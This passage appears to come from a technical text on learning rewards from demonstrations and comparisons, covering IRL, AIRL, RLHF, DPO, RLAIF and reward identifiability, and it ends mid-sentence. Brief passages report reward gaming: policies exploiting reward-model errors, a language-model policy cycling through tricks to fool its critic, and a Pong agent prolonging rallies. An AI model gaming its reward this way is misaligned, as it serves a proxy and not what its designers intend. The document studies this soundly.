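Many different policies can have the same feature totals, and Abbeel and Ng's method gives no principled way to choose among them. It also has to mix several policies when the expert makes mistakes. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, solved both problems by modelling the expert as somewhat random. Among all probability distributions over trajectories that match the expert's average feature totals, they chose the one with the highest entropy, which means the most evenly spread. When actions have predictable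 results, it has the form

$$P(\tau \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau)}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\tau'} e^{R_\theta(\tau')}.$$

Here $R_\theta(\tau)$ is the return of trajectory $\tau$ under reward weights $\theta$. Trajectories with equal returns are equally likely, and each extra point of return makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. The learner looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable.

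The normalising sum $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, so the learner has to compare the demonstrations with the alternatives. Adding 5 to the return of every trajectory leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the numerator and $Z$ grow by the same factor. Without $Z$, the learner could raise any demonstration's score by raising the reward everywhere.

Suppose the robot's three options are the only possible trajectories. Their intended returns are 0 for route A, 4 for route B and 0 for staying put, so the model gives a demonstrator a probability of

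$$P(B) = \frac{e^4}{e^4 + e^0 + e^0} = \frac{54.6}{56.6} \approx 0.965$$

of walking around the rug. The remaining 3.5% is split evenly between the other two options.

Now suppose the learner's current guess leaves out the rug penalty but is otherwise correct. The returns become 6, 4 and 0, and the probability of route B falls to 0.12, while route A gets 0.88. The designer demonstrates route B. To make route B more probable, the learner changes each weight in proportion to the feature's total in the demonstrations minus its average total under the current guess.

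| Feature | Total on route B | Average under the current guess | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door reached | 1 | 0.998 | +0.002 |
| Steps | 6 | 4.23 | +1.77 |
| Steps on the rug | 0 | 1.76 | −1.76 |

If the learner moves each weight by a tenth of the difference, the rug weight goes from 0 to −0.18 and the step weight from −1 to −0.82. The probability of route B rises from 0.12 to 0.21, and further updates raise it more. The update also weakens the step penalty, which was already correct, because several sets of weights can explain the same choice. A demonstrator who minds extra steps less would also be more likely to take the long way round.

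A real task has too many trajectories to list, since their number grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues computed the sum backwards from the destination. For each state, they added up the exponentials for all the ways to finish from there, using the totals already computed for states one step closer to the end.

They applied the method to 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. The reward had 22 features, such as miles of interstate and the number of hard left turns. To save time, they compared each demonstrated route only with a limited set of reasonably good routes. On trips held out from training, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for a model that chose the fastest route and 75.3% for an earlier IRL method.

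When actions have random results, the formula is only an approximation. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, handles this case. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) described it as the most popular formulation of IRL at the time. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner, 2015) replaced the weighted sum of hand-picked features with a neural network. The update still raises the reward of states the expert visits more often than the current model predicts and lowers it for states the expert visits less often.

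### Estimating the normalising sum from samples

Working backwards through every state is possible on a road map but not for a robot arm, whose joints can take any angle and whose exact dynamics may be unknown. In guided cost learning, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) estimated the sum from $N$ sampled trajectories instead:

$$Z(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)},$$

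where $q(\tau_j)$ is the probability with which the sampler produces trajectory $\tau_j$. Dividing by $q$ corrects for trajectories that the sampler picks too often.

The estimate of $Z$ depends heavily on the sampler. In the rug example, $Z$ is 56.6 under the intended reward, but a sampler that chooses equally between route A and staying put, and never tries route B, would give an estimate of 2. The trajectories with the highest returns dominate the sum, so the sampler has to find them. Guided cost learning therefore samples from a policy that it trains on the current reward. It alternates between improving this policy and updating the reward, so it doesn't need to solve a full reinforcement learning problem before every reward update. But Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered the method inefficient because it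 works with whole trajectories, and noted that it needed extra constraints designed for each domain.

### Learning from a discriminator

Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* interprets the loop in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm as a contest. One part looks for a classifier that can distinguish the expert from all the policies so far, and the other looks for a policy that the classifier misclassifies as the expert. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon published in 2016, runs this contest between two neural networks, a discriminator and a policy. The discriminator estimates the probability $D(s, a)$ that a state and action came from the expert. The policy's reward increases with this probability, and the two networks train in turn.

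GAIL is designed only to produce a policy. Once the policy matches the expert, the discriminator's best output is 0.5 for every state and action. Fu and colleagues point out that this makes the discriminator useless as a reward, since a new agent would learn nothing from a constant score.

Their own method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), builds the policy's probabilities into the discriminator:

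$$D(s, a, s') = \frac{e^{f(s, a, s')}}{e^{f(s, a, s')} + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

The policy trains on the reward $\log D - \log(1 - D)$, which simplifies to $f - \log \pi$. At the end of training, $D$ is still 0.5 everywhere, but this now requires $f = \log \pi$, so $f$ measures how strongly the expert prefers each action. If the designer starts along route B 96.5% of the time and along route A 1.8% of the time, $f$ is −0.04 for the first move of route B and −4.03 for the first move of route A. The gap of about 4 is the difference between the two routes' intended returns.

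That number is informative, but it depends on this particular room. It attaches the whole advantage of route B to its first move, although the first step itself costs only 1. If somebody later blocks the far end of route B, $f$ will still favour setting out in that direction. To separate what the expert wants from the layout of the room, Fu and colleagues split $f$ into two learned functions:

$$f(s, a, s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

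The last two terms have the form of potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell proved leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The function $h$ can absorb the information about which way to go, leaving $g$ to represent the reward for being in each state. The designer then keeps $g$, discards $h$ and trains a new policy when the task changes.

Fu and colleagues proved that $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant if actions have predictable results, the true reward depends only on the state, and the environment meets a technical condition on how its states connect. The constant does no harm when all runs have the same length, but it can make long runs look better or worse than they should when lengths vary.

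In the AIRL experiments, researchers trained the experts on a known reward, hid it from the learner, and then changed the environment. Policies trained on AIRL's rewards still performed well, while GAIL and a version of AIRL without the split failed. When the environment stayed the same, AIRL and GAIL performed about equally. An engineer who only needs to reproduce a behaviour in one fixed setting therefore gains little from a reusable reward.

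### Routes in Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues used IRL to learn what travellers want from a route, which was to their knowledge the largest published application of IRL. The road network had 200 million states, and the training data included 110 million trips. The previous system minimised travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things such as U-turns and unpaved roads. Worldwide, it picked exactly the route the driver took on 42.8% of trips. The learned reward raised this to 49.6%, a relative gain of 15.9%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, which they could test only in a smaller set of cities, the relative gain was 24.1%.

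The researchers chose to learn a reward rather than a policy because a trip can end anywhere. A policy would have to specify the right turn at every junction for every destination, whereas the reward for a road segment is the same wherever the traveller is going. Google can compute the rewards once, store them and use an ordinary route search to answer each request.

Training took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single GPU, even with several shortcuts. Maximum-entropy IRL considers all possible routes, which is accurate but slow. An older alternative uses only the single best route, which is fast but works poorly with noisy data. A combined method considers every option for the first few steps and then assumes the best route from there. In tests, using ten steps gave the highest accuracy and trained 70% faster than maximum-entropy IRL.

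However, the choice of IRL algorithm had little effect on accuracy. When both used the largest reward model, the new algorithm was only about 0.4% more accurate than the next best one in the test cities. The size of the reward model mattered much more. With a simple weighted sum of road features, the new algorithm matched 45.5% of car trips, against 42.7% for the hand-tuned system. With a neural network and a separate adjustable reward for every road segment, it matched 50.3%.

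Separate rewards for each road segment can correct mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it had a gate, but the gate was never closed and drivers used the road all the time. The model learned a large positive reward for that segment. But a correction for one segment cannot help on a newly built road, and models trained in one region did worse in others.

Matching drivers' routes is also an imperfect test of the learned reward, since people sometimes miss a turn or don't know a better way. The researchers removed trips with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual lengths, but still expected the model to learn some rewards that did not reflect what travellers wanted. Ziebart and colleagues had discarded about 30% of their taxi trips for similar reasons. Few other tasks have enough demonstrations for designers to discard such a large share.

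### Rewards for language models from expert answers

For a language model, a demonstration is usually a question with an expert's answer. The standard way to use it is supervised fine-tuning, a form of behavioural cloning that trains the model to reproduce the answer token by token. But expert answers rarely include all the reasoning behind them. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to train models to reason before answering, without a program to check the answers.

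Their starting point is close to the maximum-entropy formula. Suppose a model trains on a reward $r(a, q)$ for giving answer $a$ to question $q$, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, measured by KL divergence. The best policy is then

$$\pi^*(a \mid q) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid q)\, e^{r(a, q)/\beta}}{Z(q)}.$$

The rule for updating the reward is also familiar: raise it for the expert's answers and lower it for the model's own.

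RARO takes its reward from a critic, which compares an expert's answer with the policy's answer to the same question and either picks out the expert's or declares a tie. The policy receives a reward of 1 if the critic picks the wrong answer and a smaller reward for a tie. The critic receives 1 for finding the expert's answer and some reward for a tie. A single language model serves as both policy and critic. An earlier version of the critic looked at one answer at a time and decided whether an expert or the policy had written it. As the policy improved, that critic could only guess, and training became unstable.

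The table compares RARO with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning that uses rewards from a program that checks the answers (RLVR). In the Countdown puzzle, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24. GPT-5 compared each poem with an expert's poem on the same prompt.

| Task and model size | Supervised fine-tuning | RARO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7% correct | 54.4% correct | 57.7% correct |
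| Mathematics, 7 billion parameters | 42.3% correct | 57.5% correct | 66.2% correct |
| Poetry, 7 billion parameters | 5.9% preferred | 25.0% preferred | no checker exists |

On the mathematics problems, fine-tuning did no better than the original model, which got 44.2% right. RARO did much better than fine-tuning but did not match RLVR, which uses a checker, and the gap was wider on the harder task. RARO also needed more training steps than RLVR on Countdown, because its critic has to learn to tell good answers from bad ones before its rewards are useful. The case for RARO is therefore strongest in fields such as writing, where there is plenty of published expert work but no program can grade it. The evidence there is weaker, since the poetry result depends on another model's judgments.

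Training the policy against the critic also led the policy to cycle through a fixed set of tricks, returning to an old one once the critic could no longer detect it. To counter this, Cai and colleagues drew half of the critic's training examples from a store of past answers. With the full method, a model with 1.5 billion parameters got 41.3% of the mathematics problems right. Without the store, it got 35.4%, about the same as with supervised fine-tuning. On poetry, the rewards of both the policy and the critic swung up and down during training even with the store.

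The critic remains useful after training. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote 16 answers to each mathematics problem and the critic chose among them in a knockout tournament, accuracy rose to 53.6%. But Cai and colleagues found it hard to extract a stable set of criteria from the critic's explanations, and its preferences could differ greatly between stages of training. A designer therefore can't check what this critic rewards the way they can read the learned weight on a collision or a hard left turn.

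## How is a reward learned from comparisons?

Inverse reinforcement learning needs somebody who can do the task, or at least steer the robot through it, and for some tasks nobody can. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot with many joints and a body unlike a person's. Hardly anyone could demonstrate a good movement with such a robot, but most people could watch two clips of it and pick the better one. Comparisons can also help a designer who cannot decide how heavily to penalize a step on the rug, but can still look at routes A and B and choose B. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons rather than numerical scores because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing.

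### From choices to a score

To turn choices into a reward, the learner needs an assumption about how judges choose. Most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a judge prefers trajectory $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ as

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{R(\tau_1)}}{e^{R(\tau_1)} + e^{R(\tau_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2))}},$$

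where $R$ is the return. Only the difference between the returns matters. In the rug example, route B has an intended return of 4 and route A of 0, so a judge prefers B with probability $1/(1 + e^{-4})$, or about 0.98. Route A and staying put both return 0, so the judge picks either one half the time. The Elo ratings of chess players work in a similar way, with the gap between two ratings predicting how often one player beats the other.

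This is the maximum-entropy formula from inverse reinforcement learning with only two trajectories in the normalising sum, so the learner can calculate the sum exactly.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the judges' choices as probable as possible. For a pair in which the judge preferred $\tau_w$ to $\tau_l$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(R(\tau_w) - R(\tau_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

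Suppose the current reward model leaves out the rug penalty. It scores route A at 6 and route B at 4, so it gives the judge's choice of B a probability of only 0.12. The loss is 2.13, compared with 0.02 under the intended reward. As with demonstrations, the update adds a rug penalty but also wrongly weakens the step penalty. The judge can correct the step penalty by comparing two routes that avoid the rug but differ in length.

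### Backflips from 900 comparisons

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at once. The policy acted in a simulated environment and trained on the reward model's current output. The system cut pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, from the policy's recent behaviour and showed them to a person. The reward model trained on all the comparisons so far. The person could also call two clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or decline to compare them. Because people sometimes slip even when the choice is obvious, the researchers assumed that 10% of answers were random. With this correction, the predicted chance that a judge picks route B would be 93%.

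"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" first tested the method on tasks with a known reward, which was hidden from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, were mixed. On Qbert, the agent never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. On the racing game Enduro, it did better than the same algorithm trained on the game score. An untrained agent rarely overtakes another car by chance, and the judges favoured any progress toward overtaking, which gave the agent a denser signal than the score. Each result with human judges came from a single training run.

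The researchers then taught behaviours that had no reward function. From 900 comparisons, which they made themselves in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips and land upright each time.

The timing of the comparisons mattered as well as their number. When the researchers collected all of them at the start of training, the policy soon reached situations that the reward model had never seen. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to win any, so rallies went on indefinitely.

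### From robots to language models

OpenAI applied the method to its language model GPT-3, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe. The resulting models, called InstructGPT, went through three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good responses to some of roughly 13,000 prompts, which came from customers and from the contractors themselves. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations.
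2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses from the models. A ranking of four contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. The researchers trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on these pairs, using the Bradley-Terry loss.
3. The fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The reward model scored each response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) updated the policy.

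In the last step, the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ also contained a penalty:

$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the fine-tuned model from the first step. If the new policy is 20 times as likely as that model to write a certain response, the logarithm is about 3, and with $\beta = 0.5$ the response's reward falls by 1.5. The average of the logarithm over the new policy's responses is the KL divergence. The penalty keeps those responses similar to the text the reward model was trained on, because a policy that moves too far from it can exploit the reward model's errors.

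Contractors preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Training lowered scores on several standard language tests, but the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text.

The reward model also reflected the instructions given to the contractors. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT's answer was that nobody could predict it accurately, followed by a list of factors such as the ball's weight. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims.

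### A policy that contains its own reward

RLHF needs a reward model and then a second stage of training that uses it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the formula that Cai and colleagues used for the best policy under a KL penalty: multiply the starting model's probability of each response by $e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$, then divide by the normalising sum $Z(x)$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

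$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The first term measures how much more likely the best policy is to write this response than the starting model was. The second is impractical to compute, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. But it is the same for all responses to one prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences in reward, so it cancels. Substituting the reward into the Bradley-Terry loss leaves a loss that contains only the policy and the starting model:

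$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

For example, suppose a robot's starting policy picks routes A and B equally often, and the judge's choices imply that B's reward is 4 higher than A's. If $\beta = 1$, the best policy multiplies the odds of B by $e^4$, or about 55, and takes route B 98% of the time. If $\beta = 2$, the penalty for moving away from the starting policy is larger, so the best policy multiplies the odds by only $e^2$, or about 7, and takes route B 88% of the time. DPO trains the policy toward these odds directly from the pairs. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly. In the DPO paper's experiments, a language model trained without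 this weighting could start to produce degenerate text.

The main advantage of direct preference optimization (DPO) is simplicity, since it needs no separate reward network and the policy doesn't have to generate text during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists lower complexity and more stable training as its advantages. In the original tests, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, and Rafailov and colleagues could not get a publicly available PPO model to work well enough for a direct comparison on dialogue.

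DPO lacks some of the uses of a separate reward model. InstructGPT's reward model could score new responses to prompts that no contractor had seen, whereas basic DPO learns only from a fixed set of pairs. Those pairs may come from a model unlike the current policy, the same situation that led to the endless rallies in Pong. A separate reward model can also train a second policy, or pick the best of many responses after training. A designer can still compute DPO's implied reward from the two models' probabilities, but it changes with every update to the policy, so the designer has no fixed reward to test before training begins. Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO generalises to new kinds of prompt compared with an explicit reward model, although it did better than PPO in one test on news articles.

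### Rankings and strength of preference

The InstructGPT researchers broke rankings into pairs, but the Plackett-Luce model assigns a probability to the whole ranking. It assumes the judge picks the best option from the full set, then the best of those left, and so on. For the robot's three options, the judge picks route B first with probability 0.965 and is then equally likely to pick either of the other two, so the order B, A, stay put has a probability of about 0.48. DPO also works with this model.

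A simple choice also doesn't record how strongly the judge preferred one response. If one judge compares two responses once, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores grows, so only other data or limits on the network stop training from widening it. A graded label gives the gap a definite target. For example, if the label puts 60% on one response and 40% on the other, the loss is lowest at a gap of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Many judgements of the same pair would give similar information, but they are expensive, and for most of InstructGPT's comparisons only one contractor judged the pair.

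### Judging the decision

The Bradley-Terry model usually assumes that a judge who sees only a short clip adds up the reward inside it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also consider where the clip starts and ends. In one of their examples, a car speeds toward a brick wall, but the clip stops before the crash. In another, a car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The scrape reduces the reward and the first clip contains no penalty, so a judge who added up rewards would prefer the car that is about to crash.

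They propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how much it falls short of the best possible behaviour. If actions have predictable results, the regret of clip $c$ is

$$\text{regret}(c) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big[R(c) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big],$$

where $R(c)$ is the reward inside the clip and $V^*(s)$ is the highest return available from state $s$. The probability of preferring a clip then follows the Bradley-Terry formula with regret, counted negatively, in place of the return.

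Suppose one clip shows the robot taking the first two steps of route B, and another shows it taking one step and then stepping back. Each clip has two steps, so its total reward is −2. The best return from the start is 4. After two steps along route B, the robot can still earn 6, so the first clip has a regret of 4 − (−2 + 6) = 0. The second clip ends back at the start, so its regret is 4 − (−2 + 4) = 2. A judge who compares total rewards has no preference, but one who compares regrets picks the first clip 88% of the time.

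To see which model fits people's preferences better, Knox and colleagues taught participants a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid, with rewards stated in dollars, and asked them to compare clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. On preferences held out from fitting, the regret model had an average loss of 0.57 and the usual model 0.62, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in reward, participants' choices still depended on the values of the start and end states.

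With only about 20 to 90 preferences, rewards learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal policies more often than those learned with the usual model. With several hundred, both always led to near-optimal policies. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the usual model. Without them, it did worse than a policy that moved at random.

This is good evidence that people look beyond the reward inside a clip, but it comes from one small game whose rewards the participants already knew. The regret model also assumes that judges can recognise good decisions, and it is harder to train because the best return from a state depends on the reward still being learned. The choice between the two models may matter less for language models, because both make identical predictions when the two trajectories start in the same state and run to the end, and actions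 have predictable results. Two complete responses to the same prompt meet these conditions.

### Comparisons from an AI model

Collecting comparisons from people is slow and expensive, so researchers began asking language models for them instead. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained an assistant to avoid harm with no human labels for harmfulness. They wrote a list of roughly ten principles, which they called a constitution. The first stage began with a model trained only to be helpful. It answered prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, then criticised each answer according to a principle and rewrote it. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, this fine-tuned model produced pairs of responses, and a language model chose the response in each pair that better followed a principle. The researchers trained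 a preference model on these choices and on human comparisons for helpfulness, and used it to supply the reward for reinforcement learning.

Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than assistants trained on human labels for harm. But the comparison partly reflects a change in instructions. In earlier work, crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, while those who evaluated the new assistant were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers.

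In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared human and AI labels more directly. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They showed a large language model a prompt with two numbered responses and recorded the probabilities it gave to answering "1" and "2", which produced graded labels such as 60% to 40%. Because the order of the responses could affect the choice, they asked once in each order and averaged the results. They then trained a smaller model with either these labels or human ones, and human evaluators compared each resulting policy with the same fine-tuned baseline.

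| Source of labels | Summary preferred to baseline's | Helpful reply preferred to baseline's | Replies rated harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% | 76% |
| AI model | 71% | 63% | 88% |
| None (baseline) | – | – | 64% |

The differences between human and AI labels were not statistically significant for summaries or helpful dialogue. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. The labelling model's greater size may explain part of the gain, but evaluators still preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline 68% of the time when the labeller was no larger than the policy. AI judges are also useful outside text. Yu and colleagues describe training a reward model on preferences that other models generate from images of an agent's behaviour.

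Extra labels reduce random errors but not a bias that the labels share. An AI judge that ignores the rug will pick route A over route B 88% of the time. Ten thousand of its labels would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong reward, while a few dozen from the designer would reveal the problem. Lee and colleagues found no benefit from adding AI labels to human ones. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes newer theoretical work on combining many biased AI labels with a few good human ones, including conditions under which a learner can recover human preferences.

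This describes much of how researchers use preference data in 2026. AI labels replace human comparisons or add to them, and human labels can help correct AI judges. The review treats verifiable rewards as another extension of RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book with the same main title, adds that model judges, which were first used to label pairs, now also evaluate finished models and grade responses against rubrics.

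### Whose intent the reward expresses

Several groups shaped the preferences used to train InstructGPT, according to Ouyang and colleagues. Contractors, most of them English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, chose between the model's outputs. The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. Customers wrote most of the prompts, but the contractors often could not know what a customer wanted. Many other people who would use the model or be affected by it had no part in the process.

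Even the contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, and the Bradley-Terry model reduces such disagreement to a single score for each answer. Suppose 88 out of 100 judges firmly prefer one answer and 12 firmly prefer the other. The fitted gap between the two scores is about 2, the same as if every judge were slightly unsure and had an 88% chance of picking the first answer. A policy that maximises this reward gives everybody the majority's answer. Ouyang and colleagues suggest training models that can adapt to the preferences of different groups, but they note that somebody would still have to decide which groups to represent.

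With AI labels, fewer people have a direct say in the reward. Bai and colleagues argue that a short list of principles is at least easier to inspect than tens of thousands of private labels, and the people who write it can change it without collecting new comparisons. But a principle such as avoiding harm settles few cases by itself, so the labelling model has to interpret it using what it learned from its training text and human feedback. Bai and colleagues chose their principles in what they call a "fairly ad hoc" way for research, and recommended that a wider group revise them.

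## How much of the designer's intent do demonstrations and comparisons reveal?

Someone who gives a demonstration or a comparison has picked one course of action over others. The unifying formalism of Jeon and colleagues treats many kinds of human feedback as such a choice. It gives the probability that a person with reward $R$ picks option $c$ as

$$P(c \mid R) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta R(\psi(c'))}}.$$

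The designer has to supply the set $C$ of options the person could have chosen and a mapping $\psi$ from each option $c$ to the robot trajectory it stands for, whose return is $R(\psi(c))$. $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and for very large $\beta$ it is almost always the best one. With $\beta = 1$, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model if $C$ contains two trajectories, and the maximum-entropy model of a demonstrator if $C$ contains every trajectory.

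Suppose the robot is given the three terms in the designer's reward, but not their sizes. Reaching the door adds $g$, each step subtracts $s$, and each step on the rug subtracts a further $r$. Route A then returns $g - 4s - 2r$, route B returns $g - 6s$, and staying put returns 0. If the person always picks the best option, each kind of feedback gives the robot an inequality.

| Feedback | Options | What each option stands for | What the robot learns |
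|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison: the person prefers B to A | The two trajectories shown | Itself | $r \ge s$ |
| Demonstration: the person steers along B | Every trajectory the person could have shown | Itself | $r \ge s$ and $g \ge 6s$ |
| Switching off, as the robot is about to start on A | Switch off, or do nothing | Staying where it is, or completing A | $g \le 4s + 2r$ |
| Hand-written reward that leads to B in training | Every reward the designer might have written | The trajectories the robot takes in training under that reward | $r \ge s$ and $g \ge 6s$ |

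The comparison gives no information about $g$, because both routes reach the door. It shows only that the penalty for two steps on the rug is at least as large as the penalty for two extra steps. The demonstration also rules out staying put as a better choice, so the reward for reaching the door must be at least as large as the penalty for six steps. Switching the robot off shows that staying put is at least as good as route A, but not that it is better than route B, which the robot was not about to take.

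The last row implies that a robot should treat a written reward as evidence about the intended one. The robot given half the intended rug penalty took the right route in the training room but crossed the rug in a room with no way around it. A robot that treats that reward as evidence learns only that the intended reward favours route B in the training room, so it stays uncertain about the size of $r$ and can be cautious in the new room.

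People make mistakes, so the learner usually works with probabilities. Suppose it starts with three equally likely candidates for the designer's reward and assumes $\beta = 1$.

| Candidate ($g$, $s$, $r$) | After the comparison | After the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Intended reward (10, 1, 3) | 47% | 80% |
| No rug penalty (10, 1, 0) | 6% | 10% |
| Door worth too little (4, 1, 3) | 47% | 10% |

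The comparison can't distinguish the first candidate reward from the last, even though the last would make the robot stay put. In simulated gridworlds where the person never made a mistake, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were more useful at first, when the robot knew little about the reward, and comparisons were more useful later, for fine-tuning.

### Options that the learner gets wrong

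A demonstration gives the robot more information than a comparison because it rules out more alternatives, but the learner has to guess what those alternatives were. Suppose somebody asked the designer to show the robot a way to the door, so staying put was not an option. The designer would steer along route B even if the door were worth only 4. A learner that counts staying put as a rejected option will wrongly conclude that $g \ge 6s$, and the robot will make trips the designer would rather it skipped.

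The assumed set can also contain options the designer never considered. Suppose the designer doesn't know about a four-step path behind the sofa that avoids the rug and would return $g - 4s$. A learner that assumes the designer rejected this path in favour of route B will infer that $s \le 0$, meaning that extra steps carry no penalty or are even rewarded. A comparison avoids this problem because the learner has a record of the two trajectories the person saw.

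### What unlimited data leave open

Even with the right options, many rewards can fit the same choices. The zero reward that satisfied all of Ng and Russell's constraints also satisfies every inequality in the first table. We can rule out the zero reward by assuming a noisy demonstrator, though other ambiguities remain. Under that assumption, a person with no preferences would pick each of the three options equally often, but the designer nearly always picks route B.

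*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what stays undetermined about the reward even when the data is unlimited and the model of the person is correct, including its value of $\beta$.

| Unlimited data | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| A policy that uses every optimal action | Any change to the reward that keeps the same actions optimal |
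| Noisy demonstrations | Shaping terms, how the reward for a random step is divided among its outcomes, and rewards for moves the person can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping terms with the same potential at every starting state, and rewards for unreachable moves |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Only rewards for impossible moves |
| Error-free comparisons of clips of any length | Rewards for impossible moves, the scale of the reward, and in some environments more |

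A judge who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more than one who never does, because the frequency of the mistakes shows how much better one option is. If the judge picks route B over route A 98% of the time, the learner can work out that B's return is about 4 higher, but if the judge picks B every time, the learner can tell only that B is better. This works only if the mistakes follow exactly the formula the learner assumes.

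In practice, $\beta$ is also unknown, so the reward's scale is undetermined even with noisy data. Doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ changes none of the formula's predictions. The scale doesn't affect which policy is best unless the designer adds another term to the reward, such as a KL penalty.

Most of these ambiguities are harmless if the robot will work in the room where it learned the reward. The shaping theorem shows this for shaping terms, for instance. Skalse and colleagues note an exception: error-free comparisons reveal only the order of outcomes. That is not enough for a robot choosing between a certain outcome and a gamble between a better one and a worse one, because the choice depends on how much better and how much worse they are.

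An ambiguity in the reward that is harmless in one environment can cause a serious error in another. Suppose a wet patch beside the rug makes the robot slip onto the rug on 20% of steps. The intended reward is −1 for a step that stays off the rug and −4 for a slip, which averages −1.6. A learned reward of −2 for staying off and 0 for slipping has the same average, so it predicts the same behaviour. In a wetter room where half the steps end in a slip, the intended average falls to −2.5 but the learned one rises to −1, so the robot would now prefer the slippery path.

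Skalse and colleagues proved this more generally. Wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can have any average value. The result assumes that the reward can depend on the next state, as it does here.

### Watching the same person in different rooms

One remedy is to observe the person in more than one environment. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied a demonstrator who chooses somewhat randomly, with a known amount of randomness $\lambda$. Every reward that fits the demonstrator's policy $\pi$ in one environment has the form

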